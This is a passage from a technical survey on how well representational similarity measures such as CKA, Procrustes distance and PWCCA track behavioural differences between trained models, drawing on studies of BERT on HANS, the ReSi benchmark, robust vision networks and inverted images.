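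How closely models must fit the line depends on how large a difference in accuracy matters. R² describes the fit over a whole collection, which may include very weak and very strong models. Suppose the transformed accuracies after a shift have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the collection. With an R² of 0.999, the shifted accuracies of models with the same in-distribution score would still have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points when they are near 76%. With an R² of 0.95, it would be about 3.5 points, enough to make choosing between those models worthwhile. If the collection contains different architectures, they may account for some of that spread, and retrained copies of one model could vary less.

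Pools with the same in-distribution performance can behave very differently under shift, as ObjectNet and HANS show. Copies of ResNet-50 disagree on half of ObjectNet's photographs but are almost equally accurate, while the BERT models' accuracies varied widely on HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped. The BERT models averaged 19% accuracy on those pairs, so their average disagreement rate cannot have been much above 2 × 0.19 × 0.81, or 31%. Choosing a good model therefore mattered far more in the BERT pool, even though its models disagreed less.

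The cases differ in whether the disagreements mostly favour the same model. When two copies disagree on ObjectNet, each is right about equally often. The photographs vary in background, viewpoint and rotation together, so a copy that does better on one photograph has little advantage on the next. In HANS, every swapped pair tests the same shortcut, which the training data did little to discourage. A model that avoids the shortcut on one pair is likely to avoid it on others, and so to be more accurate overall.

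Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal this. The correct answer to every swapped pair is that the hypothesis does not follow, so a model's accuracy is the share of pairs for which it gives that answer. More generally, if two candidates predict a class at very different rates on the same new inputs, one of them predicts it in most of their disagreements about that class, and labelling a sample of those disagreements is likely to be worthwhile. Similar rates do not rule out a gap in accuracy, because one model could be right more often both when only it predicts the class and when only the other does.

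## How well representational measures track differences in behaviour

Differences between candidates' representations help in choosing a model if they accompany differences in behaviour after a shift. No general mathematical result guarantees that they do, so researchers have tested this on trained networks, mostly by measuring correlations.

### Distance from the best model

Ding and colleagues devised a test that later studies build on. It uses a set of models, a score f for some behaviour (such as accuracy on a challenge set) and a distance d between representations. The model with the highest score is the reference, A. For every other model B, the tester computes the difference in score, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance d(A, B), then ranks the models by each and correlates the two rankings.

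Suppose the reference model is 60% accurate on a challenge set and three other models are 40%, 20% and 5% accurate, so their accuracy gaps from the reference are 20, 40 and 55 points. If their representational distances from the reference are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12, the last two are in the wrong order, and the rank correlation between distance and accuracy gap is 0.5. A weak model would make a worse reference, because weak models can fail in different ways and so can be further from one another than from the good models.

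Some of the tests use a probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen activations to show what information they contain. In the others, the behaviour is accuracy on a challenge set, but the activations still come from ordinary in-distribution inputs. Most of these figures are averages over several layers:

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed (BERT) | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
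| Deleted directions and pretraining seed (BERT) | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (smaller BERT) | Sentence pairs that turn on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (smaller BERT) | Sentence pairs that turn on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
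| Training seed (ResNet-14) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The high correlations at the top of the table come from very large differences, such as those between an early layer and a late one. Someone choosing between finished models is dealing with smaller differences, like those in the other rows.

For McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERTs, the correlations are substantial on HANS, the challenge set of misleading sentence pairs. The distances were computed without any HANS sentences, so activations on ordinary sentences contained information about how the models would behave on unusual ones. The relation nearly disappears in the other pools. With 100 models, chance can produce a correlation of almost 0.2, so the antonym result is borderline, and there is almost no relation for numbers and corrupted images. For single types of corruption, the Procrustes correlation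 ranged from −0.23 to 0.17.

Even the HANS result does not let a developer choose a model without labels, because Ding and colleagues needed the HANS scores to find the reference model. Suppose a developer already has one model known to do well on HANS and picks the closest to it of ten new candidates. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.55 means this candidate will on average score about 0.8 standard deviations higher on HANS than a random pick. With a correlation of 0.06, the gain is less than 0.1 standard deviations.

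The test also treats models with equal accuracy as if they behaved identically. Suppose model A is 90% accurate on a two-class task, and models B and C are each 80% accurate. If B repeats all of A's errors and adds some, it disagrees with A on 10% of inputs, whereas if C shares none of A's errors, it disagrees with A on 30%. Both differ from A by ten points in accuracy, so a measure that places C further from A scores no better on the test, and may score worse.

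### Deleting directions from a representation

Ding and colleagues also tested how much of a representation they could remove before each measure detected a change. They deleted the principal components of a BERT layer (uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the smallest. After each step, they computed the distance between the original and reduced versions and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

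A distance is hard to interpret by itself, so they used the average distance between networks with different seeds as a threshold. For the last layer, the distances passed it at very different points:

| Measure | Components deleted when the distance passed the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

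The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA rated the damaged representation as more different from the original than a retrained copy was, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happened because a few large directions determine nearly all of the CKA score, as in the earlier example with made-up variances.

PWCCA had the highest correlation with differences in behaviour on HANS, but in another test it was very sensitive to the random seed. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models pretrained with different seeds, PWCCA measured a greater distance between two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. With CKA, the other model's seventh layer was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Ding and colleagues first counted PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed as a fault.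 The HANS result complicates that judgement because the models there differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, so some of the variation between seeds that looks like noise affects behaviour.

### Comparing individual predictions

Comparing predictions input by input can distinguish models that have equal accuracy. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) did this in *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 representational measures. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained ten models that differed only in their seeds. They then correlated the similarity of each pair's representations with three differences in behaviour: the gap in accuracy, the disagreement rate and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities.

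They took the activations from the final hidden layer. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which evaluates a new measure on the same benchmark, using this layer keeps the tests tied to observed behaviour because it feeds directly into the classifier.

The following results are for a graph network that classifies the nodes of a network of images, a BERT that classifies film reviews, and a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. A positive number means that models with less similar representations tended to differ more in behaviour. Neighbour overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, the number of nearest neighbours two models share divided by the number of distinct nearest neighbours they have in total.

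| Measure | Accuracy gap: graph | Accuracy gap: BERT | Accuracy gap: ResNet | Divergence: graph | Divergence: BERT | Divergence: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

For BERT, only 2 of the 24 measures had a significant positive correlation with the accuracy gap, but 14 had one with the divergence. The corresponding counts were 6 and 14 for the graph network, and 3 and 4 for ResNet-18. The 45 pairs in each test are not independent because they come from only ten models, so the tests overstate the significance of these correlations.

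Test-set noise probably explains part of the difference. The film-review set has 872 validation sentences. For models that err on 6% of them, Jordan's formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, which could easily account for most of the accuracy gaps between fine-tuned copies. No measure can correlate well with gaps that are mostly noise. The divergence adds up differences on individual sentences, so they don't cancel out as they can in the accuracy gap.

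These tests used in-distribution data, on which a tester could compute the disagreement rate directly, so they serve to check the measures, not to predict behaviour under shift. No measure did well everywhere. Across all six of the benchmark's tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was the best overall for vision, and Procrustes stayed in the top half in all three areas.

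Small choices in preparing the activations also mattered. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same size. On the graph network, the correlation with the divergence was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. But the unscaled version did better at grouping BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.49 for the scaled version.

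### Why the relation is lopsided

The earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues argues that models that behave differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the readout accounts for the whole difference, but that models with different representations can still behave similarly, as the linear networks showed. A pool may contain many pairs of this second kind, which would limit any correlation between representational and behavioural similarity.

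Almudévar and Ortega counted two representations as functionally similar if the ratio of the accuracies they supported was above 0.95. In their experiments, the probability of functional similarity approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar.

The result for very similar representations assumes a suitable readout, which a trained network may lack. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* reports on transformers of several sizes, trained from several random seeds on an artificial language with hierarchical structure. On various kinds of new input, models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the outcome depended on which representation the researchers compared.

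*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* removed parts of networks and found that all the tested measures responded more to changes in what a linear classifier could read from a layer than to changes in the network's own performance. The two can differ because a network need not use all the information its layers contain. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than the measures based on canonical correlation.

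### Planted shortcuts

*ReSi* also contains tests in which the way models are trained determines which ones should be similar. In the test closest to the problem of choosing a candidate, Klabunde and colleagues added a shortcut to the training inputs, an artificial feature that could reveal the label. For one group of five models the feature always indicated the correct label, for another it was random, and for further groups it was correct on a fixed share of the examples. They then measured similarity on test inputs with random shortcuts and checked whether models from the same group scored as more similar than models from different groups.

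The score is the area under a precision–recall curve. It is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every pair from different groups. Ranking pairs at random gives a score of about the fraction of pairs that are from the same group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five models.

| Measure | Graph network | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
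| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

On ResNet-18, 17 of the 24 measures scored at least 0.97. On BERT, none scored above 0.64, and the best three all compared nearest neighbours. Klabunde and colleagues had used validation performance to confirm that each group of BERT models behaved as intended, so the models did differ in behaviour, but they do not explain why the measures failed. Separate pretraining runs could make BERT models in the same group look different, but the ResNets were also trained separately from scratch, and most measures still separated their groups almost perfectly.

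The success on images is of limited use. The groups were trained on different data, so their members probably differed far more than retrained copies do. Also, because the shortcuts in the test inputs were random, a model's reliance on them could affect its activations separately from the true label. As with stitching, a tester who can build such inputs could run the candidates on them and compare their outputs.

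The choice of measure mattered more for subtler differences in training. When the ResNet-18 groups differed in how heavily the training images had been altered, CKA scored 0.90 and Procrustes 0.71. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' tables of similarities between inputs, scored highest at 0.98.

### Pools of very different networks

Correlations are higher when the networks have less in common. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For each set they trained new linear readouts on the models' activations, compared the resulting predictions in several ways and averaged these comparisons. They then correlated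 this average with each representational measure across pairs of models:

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity is how well a regression can predict one network's activations from another's. It is popular in neuroscience, but the regression is so flexible that it can predict an untrained network's activations from a trained one's. Measures that preserve the overall geometry of the activations did much better.

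The pool included untrained networks with random weights, and these may account for much of the high correlation. In a pool of 15 trained and four untrained networks, 60 of the 171 pairs contain one of each. The two networks in such a pair behave very differently, so a measure that only identified these pairs could correlate well with differences in behaviour. Procrustes and CKA were among the best at separating trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues did not test networks that differ only in their starting weights, which they list as future work. The new readouts also remove a difference that matters in deployment, where each candidate normally comes with its own readout.

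*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of behaviour, how language models interact in games. The researchers paired 23 open-weight models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, for a total of 276 pairs, including each model with itself. For each pair, they averaged the linear CKA between all the layers of one model and all the layers of the other, using texts unrelated to the games.

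In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave its partner a one-word hint to guess it from. The number of correct guesses rose by about 66% from the lowest to the highest similarity in the pool. More similar pairs also earned more in two other games, one about contributing to a shared pot and one about dividing a dollar. In creative tasks, they produced fewer distinct ideas, with no clear change in quality.

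Part of this could be trivial, because models that make the same choices may coordinate easily. Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the two models' choices in the three games with numerical answers. Similarity still predicted the outcome in the shared-pot and dollar games, and the difference in choices did not. In the third game, where players guess two-thirds of the average guess, the difference in choices predicted the outcome and similarity did not. Similarity also still significantly predicted cooperation when they controlled for general ability and, in a separate analysis, for model size, family, tokenizer and whether both players were the same model.

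So a representational measure can contain information about behaviour that a simple comparison of outputs misses. But the models in this study differed in architecture, training data and developer, and similarity may partly reflect things like shared training data, which retrained copies have by definition. The averaged score is also imprecise for close comparisons. One model scored 0.92 with itself, and the lowest score in the pool, 0.106, was between two sizes of Gemma 3.

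### Separating BERT models that generalise

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models with the highest accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs that test lexical overlap and the ten with the lowest, then compared all 190 pairs of models using only MNLI sentences. Even the better group had accuracies of only up to about 50% on the misleading sentence pairs.

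They joined the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another, which avoids the problems that a trained connector causes. This is possible because all the models started from the same pretrained weights, so their units still correspond. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy on MNLI at any depth. Joining models from different groups also reduced it only slightly if the cut came early, but accuracy dropped sharply once more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model.

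CKA separated the groups in the same late layers, and it must have been lower between groups than within them. The appendix describes the two groups diverging in the late layers and forming distinct clusters under a CKA-based distance, which agrees with the stitching results. The main text of the paper confusingly gives the CKA between groups as higher, which would make models more similar to those in the other group than to those in their own.

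This is the best evidence that in-distribution activations can reveal different strategies in a real candidate pool. However, Brown and colleagues used HANS scores to pick the two extremes and left out the 80 models in between. They did not try to find the groups from the activations alone. Even if that worked, the clusters would not show which group generalises.

### Why some pools give a signal and others do not

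The size of the behavioural spread matters most directly. Suppose the distances between models vary for two independent reasons, one linked to the behaviour of interest and one not, and let r be the standard deviation of the unrelated part divided by that of the related part. The correlation between distance and behaviour is then

1/√(1 + r²).

A correlation of 0.55, as on HANS, corresponds to an r of about 1.5. If the unrelated variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.21 when the behavioural spread shrinks to a third, and to 0.07 when it shrinks to a tenth. HANS accuracies ranged from 0 to nearly 60% in the test by Ding and colleagues, who suggest that the smaller spread on their other challenge sets is one reason for the weak results there.

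Separate pretraining can have the same effect by increasing the unrelated variation. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with identical representations, so every difference between them arose during fine-tuning. Models from separate pretraining runs also differ in many ways that may be unrelated to antonyms or numbers. In the formula, tripling the unrelated variation lowers a correlation of 0.55 to 0.21, the same drop as cutting the behavioural spread to a third. Ding and colleagues mention both explanations, but their experiments can't separate them because the two BERT pools differed in pretraining, model size and challenge set. Even with separate pretraining, CKA and neighbour overlap tracked differences in output among the BERT models in *ReSi*.

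The layer matters too, and more for some measures than for others. These are the HANS correlations at four of BERT's 12 layers:

| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

At layer 7, the choice of measure makes no difference. At the last layer, CKA tracks differences in behaviour much less well, while PWCCA still tracks them. A plausible reason is that the directions with the most variance there represent the three MNLI labels, on which the models mostly agree, while the differences relevant to HANS lie in directions with less variance. The last layer is therefore a poor choice for CKA in this pool, even though it is closest to the prediction.

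These figures seem to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that the groups differ only in late layers, but a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so tiny differences in an early layer can put the models in roughly the right order. Brown and colleagues also compared only the extremes, which is easier than ranking all 100 models. Potter and colleagues, by contrast, found the strongest relation with behaviour in the first third of the layers. Their models had different origins and could differ from the first layer on, whereas the early layers of BERT models fine-tuned from the same weights remain nearly interchangeable.

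The inputs may also matter, because activations cannot show how a network responds to features that never vary across those inputs. MNLI includes some pairs with full lexical overlap, so a model that relies on that shortcut may process them differently from one that does not, even when both answer correctly. Clean photographs may contain much less of the variation that noise or blur introduces, so their activations would show little about how a network responds to it.

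The more strongly a set of distances correlates with one behaviour, the less well it can track unrelated behaviours. If the models' scores on several challenge sets are uncorrelated, the squares of their linear correlations with the distances add up to at most 1. If the distances correlated equally with 12 such challenge sets, each correlation could be at most 0.29. The BERT models' HANS scores were nearly unrelated to their scores on other challenge sets, so a distance that predicts HANS accuracy well may be a poor predictor of how models handle spelling errors or negation.

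## Experiments that alter the model or the inputs

To test whether differences in representation cause differences in behaviour, researchers can change one thing, such as the readout, the activations or the inputs, and keep the rest fixed. A correlation across a pool cannot establish causation because the models differ in many ways at once.

### Replacing the readout

Adversarial training makes an image classifier resistant to small malicious changes to its input. At each step it searches for the change to a training image, up to size ε, that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) found that networks with different architectures have more similar representations when trained this way, and concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations.

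In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested whether the predictions of such networks converge too. They used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet and five values of ε from 0 (ordinary training) to 3, though not every architecture at every value. At each value they compared the activations just before the readout for every pair of models. Their four measures were CKA, Procrustes distance, the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours, and a topological measure that compares features such as clusters and loops.

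As ε increased, the representations became more alike on all four measures, but the models agreed less often on ordinary photographs. Lower accuracy explains part of the fall in agreement. The seven networks averaged 75.6% accuracy at ε = 0 and 63.0% at ε = 3, and the gap between the best and worst networks grew from 8 to 17 percentage points. Agreement was still well below the maximum allowed by the accuracy gaps, but it rose relative to the range of values possible at those accuracies. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models became more functionally diverse, but it shows that much more similar representations did not lead to more similar predictions.

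The trend was unlikely to be a quirk of CKA, since the other three measures also showed it. To find where the disagreements came from, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich separated the images on which a pair of ε = 3 models agreed from those on which it disagreed. If different representations caused the disagreements, the disputed images should have had less similar representations. Their representations were more similar by CKA, Procrustes distance and the topology measure, and less similar by neighbour overlap, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. The paper doesn't explain the higher scores. Sample size may have contributed if there were fewer disputed images, because CKA is biased upwards on small sets.

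The readout was the remaining possible explanation. To test it, they froze the ε = 3 networks and replaced their readouts with new linear ones, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs for 30 epochs. The new readouts were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. Yet they agreed with each other more often than the original readouts did, and more often than the readouts of ordinary models, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. The representations had not changed, so the readouts must account for the difference. Correlational evidence could not have shown this, because a network's representation and readout develop together during training.

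The proposed explanation is that later layers settle last, which leaves the original readouts too little time to converge. The experiment does not test this directly. The new readouts also trained on unaltered photographs, whereas the originals trained on adversarial ones. The ordinary models kept their original readouts, so retraining might have raised agreement among them too.

The trend in representations did not hold on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness when the inputs were ordinary images. The representations were highly similar at every level of robustness on ImageNet100, but not on CIFAR-10. Robust training therefore does not reliably make a pool's representations uniform.

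In *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, Yellapragada (2020) constructed a more extreme case by training two readouts on the same frozen, pretrained network. One learned to tell cats from dogs, and the other learned the same task with the labels swapped. CKA was 0.99, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two classifiers' outputs was 0.59, close to its maximum of 0.69. Restricting the features available to each readout lowered the divergence to as little as 0.29, with no change in CKA. Like the three-model example, this proves that such pairs can exist, but a model trained on swapped labels would never enter a candidate pool.

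Yellapragada tested whether a readout with less capacity follows the representation more closely, using agents trained to cross small grid worlds. The experiment compressed 64 features into eight before the final layer and measured CKA on those eight. The average rank correlation between CKA and output divergence strengthened only from −0.72 to −0.78, and many pairs with the same CKA still had different divergences.

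### Changing CKA while accuracy stays the same

Representations can also change a great deal without affecting the output. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a simple edit. Take a set of centred activations, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and edited versions approaches

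[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of the unmoved activations‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √D,

where the mean of ‖x‖² runs over all the original activations and D is their effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², with λ the variance along each principal direction.

The move creates a direction with enormous variance that records only whether an input was moved. CKA squares the variances, so this direction soon dominates the score. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated units with variance 1 and an eleventh that is always 0. Now set the eleventh unit to 10 for a random tenth of the inputs, which gives it a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9. The CKA between the two versions is

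10 / (√10 × √(10 + 9²)) ≈ 0.33.

If the unit is set to 20 instead, CKA falls to 0.09. A readout that gives this unit no weight makes exactly the same predictions throughout. The squared Procrustes distance is also affected, rising to 0.55 and then 1.07. Mean CCA stays at 1 because the original ten signals are still there.

A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. With 10,000 inputs and a D of 10, CKA approaches 0.0003 when one point of typical length moves very far.

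Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved one class's activations in the last hidden layer away from the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from either set. Moving the activations of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only when they were moved much farther.

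They then altered the network itself by continuing its training with a two-part loss. One part kept its outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pushed the CKA between each pair of its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the table of CKA scores, plotted as an image, resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In the network whose layers they had made similar, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from the other images, much as in the theorem.

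These experiments show that CKA can change without a matching change in accuracy. A correlation across ordinary models could not establish whether this is possible. The loss encouraged matching outputs, but the reported results are accuracies, and equally accurate networks can still make different predictions. The tables also compare layers within one network, not two candidate models.

Ordinary retraining may never produce such extreme changes, but milder versions do occur. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. A tester can check for this by recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations.

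CKA can also be high between networks with very different abilities. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one that had memorised random labels and one with random weights. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, although their filters looked very different and linear classifiers trained on their activations showed that the layers were not equally useful for classification.

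### Training a model to be different

If representations shape behaviour, then forcing a new model to represent inputs differently should change its errors. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, tested this with ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one network normally, then trained a second with the loss

classification error + λ · S(z, ẑ).

Here z is the second network's activations at a chosen layer, and ẑ is their reconstruction as weighted sums of the first network's activations at the same layer. S measures how much of the variance the reconstruction explains, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The linear map that produces ẑ is trained alongside the second network to be as accurate as possible, so the second network can lower the penalty only by developing activations that a linear map can't easily produce from the first network's.

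The method changed the representations drastically. In the middle of the network they became almost entirely dissimilar by CKA, though similarity partly recovered in later blocks. The effect on errors was much smaller. The ranges below cover penalties at four different layers, with λ = 1:

| | Trained independently | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ), two models | 0.52 | 0.44–0.46 |
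| Accuracy of the second model | 94.7% | 94.3–94.6% |
| Accuracy of the two-model ensemble | 95.4% | 95.5–95.7% |
| Average error consistency (κ), five models | 0.52 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Accuracy of the five-model ensemble | 95.9% | 96.0–96.1% |

Exactly one of two independently trained models is right on about 4.8% of the test images. The largest drop in κ raises this to about 5.6%, or about 80 more images out of 10,000. The second model's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

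Penalising CKA directly had less effect, with κ between 0.47 and 0.51 depending on the layer and the strength of the penalty. Another penalty, on the correlation between activations and their reconstruction, damaged the network when applied to the first layer. At the lowest strength, κ fell to 0.20, but average accuracy also fell to 84.9%. The lower accuracy accounts for some of the fall in κ, because a model with 84.9% accuracy cannot have a κ above about 0.48 with one that has 94.7%. At the highest strength, accuracy was only 36.7%.

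Wald and colleagues decided which networks received the penalty, so their results are better evidence of causation than a correlation between existing models. The penalty may still have affected errors in other ways, such as by making training harder. They tested only on in-distribution images, and it is still unknown which features the new models learned. Teney and colleagues, by contrast, tested their diversity penalty on shifted data, where it improved the best model in the pool.

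### Why the choice of inputs can matter more than the formula

In ordinary photographs, many features occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so the two networks' activations are highly correlated even though the networks use different features.

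Suppose each network has a single unit, and the two units have a correlation of 0.95 on ordinary photographs. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation, mean CCA is the absolute correlation, and the squared Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice the absolute correlation. The table shows the scores on ordinary photographs and on images in which ears and tails occur independently.

| Measure | Ordinary photographs | Ears and tails independent |
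|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean CCA | 0.95 | 0 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 0.10 | 2 |

All three formulas rate the networks as similar on the first set of images and unrelated on the second. If ears and tails always occurred together, the activations would be identical and no formula could distinguish the networks.

Image inversion, which Athanasiadis and colleagues used to generate inputs for stitching, can separate such features even if nobody knows in advance what they are. Suppose we alter an image of a toucan to match a network's activations for a photograph of a cat. If the network uses only tails, the result is ideally a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears. A second network that relies on ears will then respond to this image quite differently than to the original cat. Jones reports an average CKA of 0.67 across nine architectures trained on ImageNet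 when the inputs are ordinary photographs, and much lower values when they are inverted images.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, applied a similar method to networks that differed only in their starting weights, which makes it directly relevant to a candidate pool. They inverted each image in a set X through network A, starting from random noise. Call the new set X′. Their score, STIR, measures whether network B also responds to both sets in the same way:

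STIR(B given A) = CKA(B's activations on X, B's activations on X′).

The score can change if the two networks are swapped. A network that gives the same response to every input is unaffected by any change that does not affect A, but A may respond to changes that do not affect that network. Nanda and colleagues argue that passive observation cannot replace this test. Activations on a fixed set of photographs do not show whether a change would affect a network, because finding out requires making the change.

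The experiment used pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives two figures, the first for images inverted through one network and the second for images inverted through the other.

| Training of the two networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Same prediction on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 52%, 35% |
| Both adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 89%, 90% |
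| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41, 0.51 | 14%, 56% |

CKA on ordinary images rates the two ordinary networks as slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones. STIR, which uses inverted images, reverses that order by a wide margin, and the models' predictions confirm the reversal. Both scores use the same CKA formula, but STIR applies it to a single network's responses to two sets of images.

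Candidates that pass the same stress test can still differ in this way. Nanda and colleagues compared three adversarial training methods that produced similar accuracy on ordinary and maliciously altered images. Most pairs of networks trained by different methods had a STIR of only about 0.5.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich also used inverted images, and whether robust training appeared to make models more alike depended on which images they used. As robustness increased, predictions agreed less on ordinary photographs but more on inverted images. Representations of inverted images also became more similar with robustness on all three datasets, including the two where ordinary images showed no such trend.

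Inverted images cannot replace data from the place where a model will be used. An ordinary network's inverted images look almost exactly like the photographs they started from, so they depend on patterns that people cannot see. Two candidates may respond differently to such patterns and still do equally well on a new hospital's scans. The result also depends on the inversion method. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched in network A but differed as much as possible in network B, STIR fell to 0.10 or less for every pair, including the adversarially trained one. They concluded that this worst case is too pessimistic to be useful for comparing models.

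The choice of measure still matters with better inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues computed CKA on inverted images and found that it could differ considerably from their stitching score.

### Synthetic images and images chosen for disagreement

A tester who knows how two groups of models differ can design images that reveal the difference. *Let's disagree to agree* (Cheung, Grant and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 convolutional networks with 100 attention-based networks. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring parts of an image, while an attention layer can connect distant parts directly. The researchers therefore made images of squares placed at random distances from each other. CKA separated the two groups much more clearly on these images than on ImageNet photographs.

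CKA results also depend on how much the inputs differ from one another. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) applied CKA to slightly altered versions of individual images instead of a collection of different photographs. Standard CKA had suggested that the layers of a vision transformer are more uniform than those of a ResNet. With the altered images, the transformer's layers differed more than the ResNet's.

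Designing images by hand is harder for a pool of retrained copies, which share an architecture and offer no obvious difference to target. Cheung and colleagues propose searching existing photographs for those on which models disagree most. For each image, they count how many of the N models choose each class, written T₁, T₂ and so on, and compute

agreement = (Σ Tⱼ² − N) / (N(N − 1)).

Agreement on an image is the share of pairs of models that give the same answer. If six of ten models answer "cat" and four answer "dog", agreement is (36 + 16 − 10)/90, or 47%. Finding the images with the lowest agreement requires no labels. Researchers used 1,355 vision models to select the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement from ImageNet's validation set and from ObjectNet. Agreement on these images was lower than on the full sets for models at every level of accuracy.

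That is partly because the same models were used to choose the images, so a fair check would use some models to select the images and others to measure agreement. Low agreement can also mean that an image is ambiguous, and a pool of retrained copies may yield mostly ambiguous images. To find out whether the selected images reveal a consistent difference between candidates, a tester could label half the images and see whether the candidates that do best on that half also do best on the rest.
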